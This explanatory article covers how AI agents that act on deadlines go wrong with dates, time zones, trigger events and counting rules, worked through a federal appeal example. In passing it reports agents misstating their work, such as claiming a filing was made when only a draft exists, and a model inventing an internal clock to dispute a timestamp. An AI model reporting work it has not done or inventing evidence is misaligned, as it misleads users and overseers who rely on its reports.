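# Date arithmetic and temporal reasoning failures in deadline-bound AI agents

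## What a deadline-bound agent has to get right

A deadline-bound agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out an action that counts only if it happens by a set time, such as filing a court appeal or cancelling a subscription before it renews. Calculating the date is the smaller part of the work. The agent also has to find out what day it is, pick the event from which the period runs, read the rule correctly and get a document through a submission system before the system closes. People make mistakes with this too. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026), in *Time as Structure*, cite government figures for the UK's immigration and asylum tribunal, which marked 3% of the cases it closed in 2023/24 as late or invalid, and 9% of those it closed in the first three months of 2026.

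### A model without a clock

A deadline-bound agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one short piece, or token, at a time. Its developers shape its behaviour by training it on a very large body of text that ends at some date. The model can only produce text, so engineers connect it to a second program, the host system, which offers it tools such as a browser, a payment service or a court's filing portal. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. The host system runs the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until the task is finished or abandoned, which can take seconds or many hours. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international expert review, reports the review's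 finding that models are less reliable when a project involves many steps.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that a model in ordinary use receives text and has no direct access to elapsed time, the real time between two messages, actions or observations. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model as alternating between an active state, in which it generates text, and a standby state, in which it waits for input. The model could in theory estimate the passing seconds during generation from its speed and the number of tokens it has produced, but in standby it is in "temporal isolation" and cannot tell a pause of four seconds from a pause of four days unless something in the next message indicates how long it lasted.

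The agent therefore has to get the present date from outside, either from text the host system supplies or by calling a clock tool. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested five agents that resumed a conversation after a break. When the user's message left out the date, four of them called the clock in 157 of 168 replies (93.5%), and the fifth called it in 1 of 42. When the message included the date, the same four called the clock in 30 of 168 replies.

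A host system can also do the subtraction itself. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) did this in one variant of its experiments, putting a timestamp and a statement such as "2 minutes passed" before each message. Timestamps alone do not solve the problem. *AgentTime* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which agents had timestamps and still misjudged how old their information was.

### The vocabulary, in one case

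Suppose a user in New York has lost a civil case in the federal trial court in Los Angeles and asks an agent to appeal. The court entered its judgment on Wednesday 25 November 2026. The United States is not a party, so the user has 30 days. The agent runs on a server whose clock is set to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

The trigger event is the event that starts a period. Here it is the entry of the judgment, which in the simplest case means the clerk's recording of it in the docket, the court's official register. The day the judge signed the judgment and the day the user heard about it don't matter. The 30-day period comes from a national rule, whose current text is in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026). The period would be 60 days if the United States were a party.

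A counting rule determines the last day of a period that starts with a trigger event. Another national rule, given in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* (2026), excludes the day of the trigger event and counts every day after it, including weekends and holidays. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, the period continues until the next day that is none of these. In the Los Angeles case, this makes the last day Monday 28 December.

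In the UK employment statutes that Zhyrko and colleagues studied, by contrast, a period of three months "beginning with" a date ends the day before the corresponding date three months later. Software also differs in how it adds years to a date. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) gives the example of adding two years to 29 February 2004. Java's standard date library returns 28 February 2006, while the date command in Coreutils, a common set of Unix tools, returns 1 March. That difference can determine whether a tax exemption that ends two years after a death still applies.

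The cut-off is the exact moment, in a named time zone, after which the action no longer counts. In a federal trial court, it is normally midnight in the court's time zone for electronic filing, and when the clerk's office is scheduled to close for a paper handed in at the counter.

"Midnight in Los Angeles" is a civil time, the time that clocks and calendars show in a place. An instant is a single point in time, the same everywhere. A civil time corresponds to an instant only through a time zone, according to *civil_time.h*, a file in Google's Abseil code library. The UTC offset is the difference between local clock time and UTC at a given instant. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Sharma and Bormann, 2024) gives the example of New York in winter, which is five hours behind UTC and so has an offset of -05:00.

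Many places move their clocks in spring and autumn, so one offset does not describe a place for the whole year. A time zone is the set of rules that gives the right offset for each instant. Programs commonly look these rules up in the time zone database, a public record of past and announced offsets and clock changes. That record is never final because governments change their clock rules whenever they choose, according to *Working with Time and Timezones* (2025), draft guidance from W3C, the web's standards body. Some local times do not exist because clocks skip over them. In Los Angeles, clocks jumped from 1:59 to 3:00 a.m. on 10 March 2024, so there was no 2:34 a.m. that day.

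### Six steps, and how each one fails

With these terms the whole task comes down to six steps:

1. Establish the present time.
2. Find the trigger event and the rule that counts from it.
3. Count to the last day.
4. Convert the cut-off on that day to an instant.
5. Finish the work and submit it before that instant.
6. Act, hold or ask a person when something is unclear.

Step 6, holding or escalating, can come at any point because doubt can arise at any point. Holding means not taking the action for now, whether by declining, waiting or asking. Escalating means passing the decision to a named person, with the evidence and the time by which the agent needs an answer. The other five steps build on each other in order, and a user who sees only the final result often cannot tell which step failed.

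An agent that has the wrong current date can give wrong advice even when its arithmetic is correct. It might report that three weeks remain before a deadline when only nine days do. The server in the example can easily cause a smaller error of this kind, because in winter a UTC clock shows the next day's date from 4 p.m. Los Angeles time.

Choosing the wrong trigger event is harder to spot, because the calculation is valid and the result is a precise date. If the judge had signed the judgment on 20 November, an agent that counted from the signature would give a last day that was too early. An agent that counted from the day the user's lawyer forwarded the judgment would give one that was too late. When Zhyrko and colleagues had software extract deadlines from contracts, nearly all the errors came from choosing the wrong event to start the period, rather than from the arithmetic.

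A miscount typically moves the last day by one or leaves it on a holiday, and most of the time nobody notices because the verdict is still correct. Zhyrko and colleagues give the example of a claim presented 61 days late, which is still judged late even if the computed deadline is a day off. Only cases close to the deadline reveal the mistake.

Time zone conversion errors can shift a deadline by hours. An agent that treated a midnight cut-off in Los Angeles as midnight in New York would file up to three hours earlier than it had to, which would do no harm. If the user were in Los Angeles and the court in New York, the same mistake could make the filing up to three hours late, even though its local timestamp showed the right day. An agent could also give up too early. If it mistook its server's clock for the court's, it would abandon the appeal at 4 p.m. on the last day, with eight hours left.

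An agent can get every date right and still fail to file the appeal on time. It may report that it has filed when the portal holds only an unsent draft, or the notice may go through two minutes after midnight. Delays like this are hard to plan for because, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* points out, models cannot predict how slowly a tool will respond, how many retries a step will need or how long debugging will take.

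An agent that misjudges when to stop may act when it should have asked, confidently filing something based on a guess. Or it may ask too late, or ask nobody in particular, and miss the cut-off with its question still in an inbox. Either mistake may be an irreversible action, meaning any action, or failure to act in time, that nobody can undo without great effort or expense.

### A judge's date that was wrong

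An agent can avoid most of the counting by copying the deadline from an authoritative document, but the document may be wrong, as it was in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowles v. Russell* (2007). Keith Bowles, convicted of murder in Ohio, lost a federal challenge to his conviction and missed the 30-day deadline to appeal. On 12 December 2003 he asked the court to reopen the appeal period, as the law permits for someone who did not receive notice of the decision in time. The judge granted the request on 10 February 2004 but allowed 17 days instead of the legal 14. *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes the order: "Appeal to be filed by 2/27/04." Bowles's lawyer filed on 26 February, which met the judge's deadline but was two days after the legal one, 24 February.

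The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the appeals court had no power to hear the case. Justice Thomas reasoned for the majority that because Congress had written the time limit into a statute, it limited the courts' jurisdiction, meaning their authority to decide the case at all. Judges have "no authority to create equitable exceptions to jurisdictional requirements", so the limit applied even though the trial judge had made the mistake. Justice Souter called the outcome "intolerable" in dissent.

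Souter also pointed out that checking the judge's arithmetic would not have exposed the error, because the 14 days ran from the entry of the order and the copy mailed to the lawyer showed only the date of signature. Those dates can be weeks apart. An earlier judgment in the same case was dated 10 July 2003 and entered on 28 July. Had the clerk entered the February order on the 13th, the judge's deadline would have been correct.

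Souter's conclusion that relying on the judge's date was reasonable is persuasive as a judgement about fairness, but the mistake was still avoidable. A court does not enter an order before the judge has signed it, so counting 14 days from the signature gives a date that cannot be too late, whatever entry date the docket shows. An agent that compared this date, 24 February, with the judge's, 27 February, would have had a good reason to file by the earlier one.

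### Why a day late is worse than a day early

That reasoning works because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences. In a footnote to *Bowles*, the majority mentioned Ryan Heath Dickson. The Supreme Court's clerk had refused his petition some months before because it arrived one day late. Texas executed Dickson in April 2007 without any justice having seen the petition.

In *Parrish v. United States* (2025), a prisoner received the judgment against him three months after the court had issued it, and he sent his notice of appeal before any judge had reopened the time to appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court let the appeal go ahead. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a notice that arrives after the reopened period has ended "can no longer serve its purpose", whereas one that arrives before it begins is "merely early" and takes effect when the period opens. Rule 4 similarly treats a notice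 filed after the court announces its decision, but before the clerk enters it, as filed on the date of entry.

A trial court may extend the time to appeal if a party asks within 30 days after the deadline and shows excusable neglect or good cause. It may also reopen the time for a party who did not receive notice of the judgment within 21 days of its entry. The agent should not plan on either, because both depend on a judge's discretion and on facts the agent does not control.

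Current models can err in the more harmful direction. Zhyrko and colleagues gave three GPT models the papers in seven timeliness rulings from UK employment cases. In six of the 21 answers, the verdict contradicted the model's working, and each time the model called a late claim timely.

The advice to file early, however, is about appeals, and even there it has a drawback. Souter noted that a notice of appeal starts the time limit for the record of the case, which in turn starts the time limit for the written argument, so a careful lawyer may want to wait. Some other procedures don't protect early filings in the same way. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) was still proposing in December 2025 to give early petitions under Rule 15, which covers court review of agency decisions, the protection that early notices of appeal have had since 1993.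 The appellate rule amendments that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered for 1 December 2026 change only a form, so they don't add that protection.

Outside the courts, acting too early is often the more harmful mistake. Someone who cancels health insurance a week before the new policy starts is uninsured for that week. A company that pays an invoice before checking the delivery loses its best means of getting faults fixed, and a customer who ends a phone contract a day before the minimum term ends may owe a fee. For actions like these, the agent needs to know the first safe day to act as well as the last.

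## Establishing the present date and how old the information is

An agent needs today's date to know whether it is too early or too late to act, but a language model starts out with the wrong one. Its training text stops at a cutoff and doesn't show how long ago that cutoff was. The technology magazine Stuff puts the end of GPT-5.5's training knowledge at 1 December 2025. An agent that ran on this OpenAI model and treated the cutoff as today's date would have been almost a year behind when the Los Angeles court entered its judgment on 25 November 2026.

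The host system can supply the date in the model's instructions, in message timestamps or through a clock tool, but each can fail.

### The year that training leaves behind

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured where models place the present. They took 13 base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training, and gave them sentence openings such as "In 1960 there". For each year they compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. The first year in which the past tense lost was the model's implicit current year, and on average it fell within about ten months of the end of the training data.

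When asked outright for the year, two versions of the open model OLMo2, whose training data ended in 2023, gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016 during general training. Both answered 2023 only after developers had trained them to follow instructions.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a date in the instructions changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. A model can therefore state that it is 2026 and still choose verbs as if it were 2023. The study did not test agents at work, and choosing the wrong verb does not show that a model would miss a deadline. But the result suggests that giving a model the correct date at the start of a conversation may not affect everything it writes afterward.

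A model that isn't given the date may make one up. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reproduces an exchange about a script whose output carried a 2025 timestamp. The model replied that it was 3 April 2024 according to its "internal system clock and calendar data", and suggested that the clock on the computer running the script might be wrong. The model had no such clock, and the timestamp was its only evidence of the correct date.

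The same gap affects answers about recent events. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts a test in which *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some answers were badly wrong, including "That didn't happen". An agent could dismiss a new court notice in the same way.

One part of a product can give the model the date while another part doesn't. In *AI-bot mist datum op chat only* (2024), a user of the forum software Discourse reported that its AI bot got the date wrong in chat, but not in forum topics or private messages. The user estimated that roughly eight in ten chat requests that depended on the date went wrong. In one case the bot's date was nine months behind, and it gave the right date once the user asked it to check. Developers who connect a model to their own software should therefore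 test which date it receives there, because the same model's behaviour in a chat app doesn't show this.

### "Is 2027 next year?"

Android Authority (2025) reported in May 2025 that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, were getting the current year wrong. Google corrected the error within two days, but a similar one appeared in January 2026. When asked whether 2027 was next year, AI Overviews answered that 2027 was two years away from the current year, 2026, and that next year was 2028. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, also got an answer that gave the current year as 2025.

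A model asked what year comes next may start from 2025, an error that a better clock would fix, or it may start correctly from 2026 and still arrive at 2028. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the second kind of mistake when Landymore tested it. It said 2027 was not next year, gave the right date, Thursday 15 January 2026, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT also got the answer wrong at first and then corrected itself, while Google's Gemini 3 was right the first time. A likely cause is that the models were trained on a lot of text from 2025, when 2027 was two years away.

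A chatbot can correct its first sentence, but an agent that has already made a tool call based on that sentence may not be able to undo the call. AIChief's *Google AI’s temporal glitch confuses 2027 for next year*, a summary of a report in *The Verge*, describes the error returning later in AI Overviews, which cited old social media posts that had made fun of the same wrong answer.

### A date that stops moving

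A correct date becomes wrong after midnight if the host system writes it only once. Suppose the agent starts work on the appeal at 10 p.m. in Los Angeles on Sunday 27 December, with that date in its instructions. At half past midnight the instructions still give Sunday the 27th, although it is now Monday, the last day for filing. If the user asks how long is left, the agent will answer that the notice is due tomorrow. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, because the date was correct when the host system wrote it. The error is larger if the user leaves the session open for several days.

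Weekdays need the same care, since a model may recall the weekday from another year. 28 December is a Monday in 2026 but was a Sunday in 2025. An agent that has the right deadline of 28 December 2026 but uses the previous year's weekdays would conclude that it falls on a weekend and move it to the 29th, a day too late. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers discover AI can't tell the time* (2025) reported that leading systems could not reliably answer questions about dates on calendars. The host system can avoid the problem by computing the weekday in code and supplying it with the date.

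### Knowing the date and not using it

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, most agents called the clock when they had no date, but they often made mistakes afterwards. In each test, the agent had kept notes on how to prepare for a user's appointment, such as a medical check-up. The user came back 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. In 42 of 92 replies that followed a clock call, the agent still treated the appointment as upcoming. In the paper's example, a model noted on 5 June that 6 May had passed, then told the user to copy out the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow.

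The researchers examined the written reasoning behind 346 replies from four models, including tests in which the host system supplied the time. Of the 120 replies that treated the appointment as still to come, 116 followed reasoning that stated it had passed, so the models had usually noticed the date. The same four models had answered at least 69 of 70 plain questions about dates correctly. The failure rate varied widely between models. After calling the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 replies and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21.

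Doing the comparison for the model helped most. Putting the current date in the user's message cut these errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of replies. A note from the host system that also stated whether the appointment had passed cut them from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. The conversations were artificial and in Chinese, and other language models graded the replies, but noisy grading is unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

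The note had the side effect that in 102 of the 189 replies that followed it (54%), the agent used words associated with the appointment having taken place, although nobody had told it whether the user went. That count comes from matching words and includes hedged phrases, so the share of replies that assumed attendance was probably lower.

Agents had confused a scheduled event with a completed one before. Vending-Bench (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, simulates a vending machine business run by an agent. Some runs went off course after the agent assumed a delivery had been made and tried to stock goods that had not arrived. The 2026 experiment used different tasks, so it doesn't measure how much models have improved since Vending-Bench, but the confusion had clearly not disappeared. In the appeal, a calendar entry reading "file notice, 28 December" is no evidence on the 29th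 that anyone filed it, so the agent has to check the docket.

### When to look again

An agent with the right date may still rely on old information. For example, an agent that confirmed on Friday that the filing portal was working might have to decide on Monday whether to check again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested decisions like this with a dataset called TicToc.

The researchers wrote 76 scenarios. In 29 of them information changes slowly, such as airline baggage rules. In 25 it changes from time to time, such as hotel availability, and in 22 it can change within seconds, such as a stock exchange's order book. A language model generated conversations from these scenarios, and 1,864 remained after filtering. Each ends with a question that the agent can answer either from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of every conversation,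 with a short, a medium and a long gap before the final question. These gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours in the fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in the slow ones.

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions, choosing whether the agent should call the tool or answer directly. The researchers dropped the cases where the voters were unsure, which left 3,016. They scored 18 models by averaging how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always or never calls the tool scores 50%.

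The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with them, even though the researchers had removed the cases that people found hard. Stating the elapsed time added four points at most. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may have been judging the age of information by how many messages had followed it. Six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning less than 4% of the time.

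Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, considerably and most others hardly at all. Further training helped much more. The researchers trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* reports that all five improved strongly, so the skill carried over to scenarios they had not trained on.

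The 65% figure is for models from 2025 and earlier, and it measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the information had changed. The score also treats an unnecessary check and a missing one as equally bad, but a missing check is much worse for a deadline-bound agent. Checking the portal again takes a few seconds, while failing to check may make the user lose the chance to appeal. Making the agent look again before every irreversible action is safer than relying on its sense of time.

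### Small models and the question "is there still time?"

In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, Marín (2025) gave a simpler task to eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each of eight scenarios stated a time limit and the time already elapsed, and the model had to answer whether action was still possible. In one, a hazardous-materials team had to deploy within 20 minutes of an alert that had come 25 minutes earlier.

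Model size did not predict accuracy. With conversational wording, two models of 7 billion parameters and one of 3.8 billion answered every question correctly, while a model of 2.8 billion scored 45.5% and another of 7 billion scored 0%. When Marín put the same questions in a more rigid format, the three perfect scores fell to 62.5%, 37.5% and 75%. Training five of the models on 200 examples improved four and made the fifth worse.

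These figures call for caution. With only eight scenarios, the fall from 100% to 75% is a difference of two answers. The rigid format also came with stricter rules for recognising a yes or a no, which may explain part of the drop. Marín also says the models that scored 0% answered yes every time, but that would have earned them 50%, because there was still time in half the scenarios.

Marín concludes that models cannot reliably learn this skill from predicting text and need a different architecture. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against that. In the study, a 3-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to reuse a stored result or fetch a new one. Before training, it scored about 37%, whether or not the question included the elapsed time. After training on questions that included the elapsed time, it scored 98.9%.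 Plain rules in code scored 100% because the same rules had produced the answer key.

In another version, the researchers fed the elapsed time directly into the model's internal calculations instead of the text, and the model scored 93%. When they swapped in the elapsed time from a different question, it usually chose the answer that fitted the wrong time. An accurate clock is therefore more important when a model has been trained to use it.

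We can't infer from either study how often the much larger models behind today's agents misjudge a deadline. The sensitivity to wording is a reason to test any agent with several phrasings of the same question. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple deadline checks, and that advice applies to models of any size.

### Reading the clock and letting facts expire

A fact can be true when an agent makes a decision but no longer true by the time it acts. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces a power cut that will affect the whole district from 19:50. The assistant could not have found out about the power cut at 13:05, however carefully it checked.

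In their model, if a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it still holds a time τ after the last check is e^(−λτ). τ includes both the wait between checking and deciding and the wait between deciding and acting, and checking right before the decision removes only the first. Suppose a detail of the court's filing procedure changes on average once in 100 days, and the agent settles its plan on 18 December for filing on the 28th. The probability that the detail still holds at filing is at most e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A second check an hour before filing raises it above 99.9%. Real changes don't happen at a constant average rate, since courts announce maintenance and new rules take effect on fixed dates, but the formula still shows why the timing of the last check matters.

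An agent that receives news after making a plan also has to check what period the news covers. In simulations by Merimi and colleagues, models nearly always changed a plan when decisive news reached them. When the disruption would be over before the activity began, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept every plan, but Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned them all. An agent that makes this mistake might give up on filing on 28 December because of an outage that ended on the 27th.

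Given this evidence, the host system should take the date and time from its own synchronised clock, never from an email or web page. It reads the clock at the start of the session and again immediately before the action, with the second reading needed because the agent cannot reliably estimate how long its work has taken. Both times, it gives the model the date, weekday, time and UTC offset, and states in words how they relate to the deadline: "The last day is today, and 6 hours and 10 minutes remain."

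The agent also records both when it obtained each fact and when the source was written, because a page it opened a minute ago may be a month old. Each kind of fact then gets an expiry time. Some tool results come with one, but *ContractBench* (2026), which tested agents on 33 tasks with a simulated clock, found that even the leading models of the time did not reliably keep to it. The developer has to choose the expiry time for other facts. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, sorts facts into those with a stated duration, temporary conditions, and lasting changes such as a move to a new city. Its instructions are to give the latest date on which a fact could plausibly still apply, but an agent facing a deadline should use the earliest date on which the fact might have changed.

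For the Los Angeles appeal, reasonable limits would be:

| Fact | When the agent must check it again |
|---|---|
| Present date and time | For every decision that depends on it |
| Date on which the court entered the judgment | When the docket shows a new entry, and before filing |
| Text of the appeal rules | When an amendment takes effect, and before filing |
| Whether the filing portal is working | After a few minutes |
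| Login to the portal | When the portal's own time limit runs out |

Even the rules, which may seem the safest item to leave unchecked, can change. If an agent had read them on 25 November, its version would have been out of date six days later, and it would have had to check again to learn that the change did not affect its deadline.

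## Finding the event and the rule that set the deadline

An agent that knows today's date still has to find its deadline. Code can calculate the deadline if it is given the right starting event and the right rule, but the agent usually has to find both by reading. The software that Zhyrko and colleagues tested on contracts made most of its errors in choosing the event.

### Which event starts the period

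The time to appeal runs from the entry of the judgment, not from its announcement, signature or receipt. *Post-judgment Day*, a guide to federal appeal deadlines, says that Federal Civil Rule 58 requires the clerk to enter most judgments on a separate document. An agent that finds a docket entry for the judge's opinion therefore has to check whether the docket also has an entry for the judgment.

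A later event can restart the period. Under the part of Rule 4 reproduced by the Second Circuit, certain motions do this if filed on time, including one that asks the judge to overturn a jury's verdict. The period then runs for all parties from the entry of the order that disposes of the motion. Suppose the user's lawyer filed such a motion on time on 10 December and the clerk entered an order denying it on 20 January 2027. The last day to appeal would then be 19 February. A motion filed too late does not restart the period, so an agent that waited for the ruling on it would miss the original deadline.

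In British employment law, the event that starts the time limit depends on the type of claim. Acas, the public body that tries to settle workplace disputes before they reach a tribunal, explains that the period for unfair dismissal usually starts on the last day of the notice period, or on the day of dismissal if the employer gave no notice. For wage claims it starts on the day the employer paid the wrong amount, and for discrimination claims on the date of the most recent act in the claim. Going through the employer's grievance procedure does not change the limit, so the date of the letter that ends the procedure is irrelevant, even though that letter may be the newest and most official-looking document in the file.

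Some periods also pause. If a claimant notifies Acas within the time limit, the clock stops until conciliation ends, and Zhyrko and colleagues add that the claimant then has at least one month left. Suppose an employer underpaid someone on 30 September 2026, so the employee had until 29 December to claim. The employee notifies Acas on 1 December, and Acas issues the certificate that ends conciliation on 12 January 2027. The 42-day pause moves the deadline to 9 February, and the guaranteed month moves it to 12 February. If the employee had first contacted Acas on 30 December, the time limit would already have passed and the clock would not have stopped. An agent cannot calculate the final deadline until the certificate arrives, and Littler's *UK*, a law firm's note on conciliation rules that took effect in November 2026, gives the conciliation period as 12 weeks.

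### "Within", "from" and "beginning with"

Once the agent has identified the event, it has to determine whether the day of the event counts. English courts normally include that day if the period is "beginning with" it and exclude it if the period runs "from" or "after" it, according to *Zero room for error*, a guide to the case law by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Under *When periods begin and end*, a provision in English childcare regulations, a period "beginning with" a day likewise includes it, while one "within" a number of days of it does not. For example, thirty days beginning with 25 November end on 24 December, while thirty days from 25 November end on 25 December.

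In *Boxxe v Secretary of State for Justice* (2023), a company had 30 days "beginning with" the date on which it knew, or should have known, that it had grounds to challenge a public contract. Its claim was a day late if that date counted as day 1, but just in time if it counted as day 0. The judge left the question for a trial that never took place, and a judge in a 2024 case leaned towards day 1. The guide objects that a ruler starts at zero, so both wordings ought to give the same length. Whether or not that is right, the established reading gives the earlier deadline, so an agent that files by it is on time under either reading.

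The UK government once made the opposite mistake. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the cleric Abu Qatada had three months "from the date of the judgment" to appeal, and the judgment was dated 17 January 2012. Travers Smith, another law firm, says the Home Office publicly insisted that the period had ended at midnight on 16 April. Abu Qatada's lawyers appealed on the 17th, and the court accepted the appeal as on time but later rejected it.

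The same wording can also give different dates in different places. Slaw's *Unclear Days*, an article on Canadian drafting, gives the example of "at least four days between" two events, counted from a Monday. The period ends on Saturday under federal law and on Friday in Ontario.

### The counting rules compared

A complete counting rule must also cover weekends and holidays. The table shows how five rules apply to a 30-day period and an event on Wednesday 25 November 2026. For the two finance conventions, the assumed example is a contract payment due on 25 December.

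| Rule | First day counted | If the last day is a weekend or holiday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Civil Rule 6(a) and Appellate Rule 26(a) | Day after the event | Next day that is neither | Mon 28 December |
| EU Regulation 1182/71 | Day after the event | Next working day | Mon 28 December, where that is a working day |
| UK "beginning with" | Day of the event | Depends on other rules | Thu 24 December, no adjustment needed |
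| "Following" (finance) | Depends on the contract | Next business day | Mon 28 December in New York, Tue 29 December in London |
| "Modified following" (finance) | Depends on the contract | Next business day, unless it is in the next month; then the previous one | Same as "following" |

For periods stated in days, Civil Rule 6(a), as given in CustomsMobile's *Rule 6. Computing and Extending Time; Time for Motion Papers*, has the same text as Appellate Rule 26(a). EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council of 3 June 1971* (1971) also counts weekends and holidays in the middle of the period. This European rule applies to acts of the EU's Council and Commission unless those acts provide otherwise.

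The American and European rules can set different deadlines for short periods. A two-day period counted from Friday 20 November 2026 would end on Sunday, so the American rules extend it to Monday the 23rd. The EU regulation requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days, so the period ends on Tuesday the 24th. If an event at 10:20 starts a 24-hour period, the period ends at 10:20 the next day under the American rules. The EU regulation excludes the hour in which the event happened, so the period ends at 11:00 the next day.

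The American rules and the European regulation also differ when a deadline is counted back from an event. Ten days before Wednesday 16 December 2026 is Sunday the 6th. Under the American rules the count continues backwards, so the deadline is Friday the 4th. The European regulation does not move the last day of a backward period, so the deadline stays on Sunday. An agent that has learned only that weekend deadlines move to Monday would be late under both.

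Extending a period to the next working day normally helps whoever has to act before it ends, but it can also prolong a duty. EU rules once required farmers who claimed a premium for sheep to keep their ewes for 100 days. According to the preamble to a later regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, extending this period to the next working day could put "an unjustifiable burden" on the farmer.

The finance conventions adjust a payment date that a contract has already fixed, rather than counting a period. Suppose a loan payment falls on Saturday 31 October 2026. Under "following", it moves to Monday 2 November. Under "modified following", it moves back to Friday 30 October because the next Monday is in a new month. An agent that applied the courts' rule to a "modified following" loan would pay three days late.

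### The last day in the Los Angeles appeal

The clerk entered the judgment on Wednesday 25 November 2026, so the agent excludes that day. Thursday the 26th is day 1, even though it is Thanksgiving. Monday 30 November is day 5, and Friday 25 December is day 30. Because day 30 is Christmas Day and the next two days are a weekend, the period continues to Monday 28 December. If the user files electronically, it ends at midnight that day in the court's time zone.

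Each of the following misreadings produces an equally precise date:

| Misreading | Last day it gives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting 25 November as day 1 | Thu 24 December | 4 days early |
| Stopping on day 30 despite the holiday | Fri 25 December | 3 days early |
| Moving past Christmas but not the weekend | Sat 26 December | 2 days early |
| Adding 3 days for service by post | Thu 31 December | 3 days late |
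| Counting only business days (federal holidays excluded) | Mon 11 January 2027 | 14 days late |
| Using the 60-day period for cases involving the United States | Mon 25 January 2027 | 28 days late |

The mistake is tempting because the Fourth Circuit's text of Rule 26 does add three days when a party has to act within a set time after being served with a paper. The time to appeal runs from entry, so the extra days don't apply here.

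Another misreading, taking "30 days" to mean "one month", happens to give the right answer here. Because November has 30 days, the agent would still arrive at 25 December and then at the 28th. If the clerk had entered the judgment on 1 December, 30 days would end on Thursday 31 December, but one month would end on 1 January and the agent would move the deadline to Monday 4 January, four days late. A single correct result is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the rule.

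### One month after 31 January

Adding days to a date always gives one answer, but adding months may not. One month after 31 January would be 31 February, which does not exist. Monat and colleagues found that a popular Python library rounds down to the last day of February, as Java's does. Rounding up would give 1 March. Coreutils carries the surplus days over, so in a non-leap year it returns 3 March, which is later than the date it gives for one month after 1 February.

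Adding one month twice can also give a different date from adding two months. Suppose a customer starts a subscription on 31 January 2027. If the software adds a month to the previous renewal date, and uses the last day of the month when that date doesn't exist, the subscription renews on 28 February and then on 28 March. If the software counts from the original date, the second renewal is on 31 March. An agent that plans to cancel on 30 March would be two days late under the first method but in time under the second.

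The order of operations also matters. Starting from 30 March, adding a day and then a month gives 30 April if the software rounds down, while adding the month first gives 1 May. (Monat and colleagues print this example with 31 March, but from that date both orders give 1 May.) The order also affects the British tribunal limit, for which Acas tells claimants to add six months and then take off a day. For a problem on 31 October 2026, adding six months gives 31 April, which doesn't exist. Rounding down to 30 April and then taking off a day gives 29 April 2027, while taking the day off first gives 30 April. An agent can avoid having to choose between them by treating 29 April as the last day.

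Some laws specify how to round a period of months when the final month has no corresponding date. The EU regulation ends the period on the last day of that month, and a French rule of civil procedure also rounds down. Monat and colleagues cite the EU regulation as treating a month as 30 days, but it does so only for parts of months. Other laws don't specify a direction, so a programmer who picks one is interpreting the law, perhaps without noticing.

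To find such cases, Monat and colleagues' software first adds the months, keeping an impossible result such as 31 February, and then rounds up, rounds down or stops with an error. A sum is ambiguous if it needs rounding, but not every ambiguous sum affects the outcome. For example, rounding up or down doesn't change whether one month after a given date falls on or before 15 March, because rounding only ever lands on the last day of a month or the first day of the next.

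Their analysis tool therefore evaluates a piece of legal code with both kinds of rounding and checks whether the final answers can differ. It tracks conditions on the year, month and day, such as "the day is 29 and the month is February", that together cover every possible date, so it doesn't have to try dates one by one. If it cannot prove that the two answers always agree, it reports the conditions under which they may not.

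One example comes from the rules for French housing benefits, where a limit falls on the first day of the month that contains a person's second birthday. For someone born on 29 February, that birthday is either 28 February or 1 March, and this one-day difference moves the limit by a month, from 1 February to 1 March.

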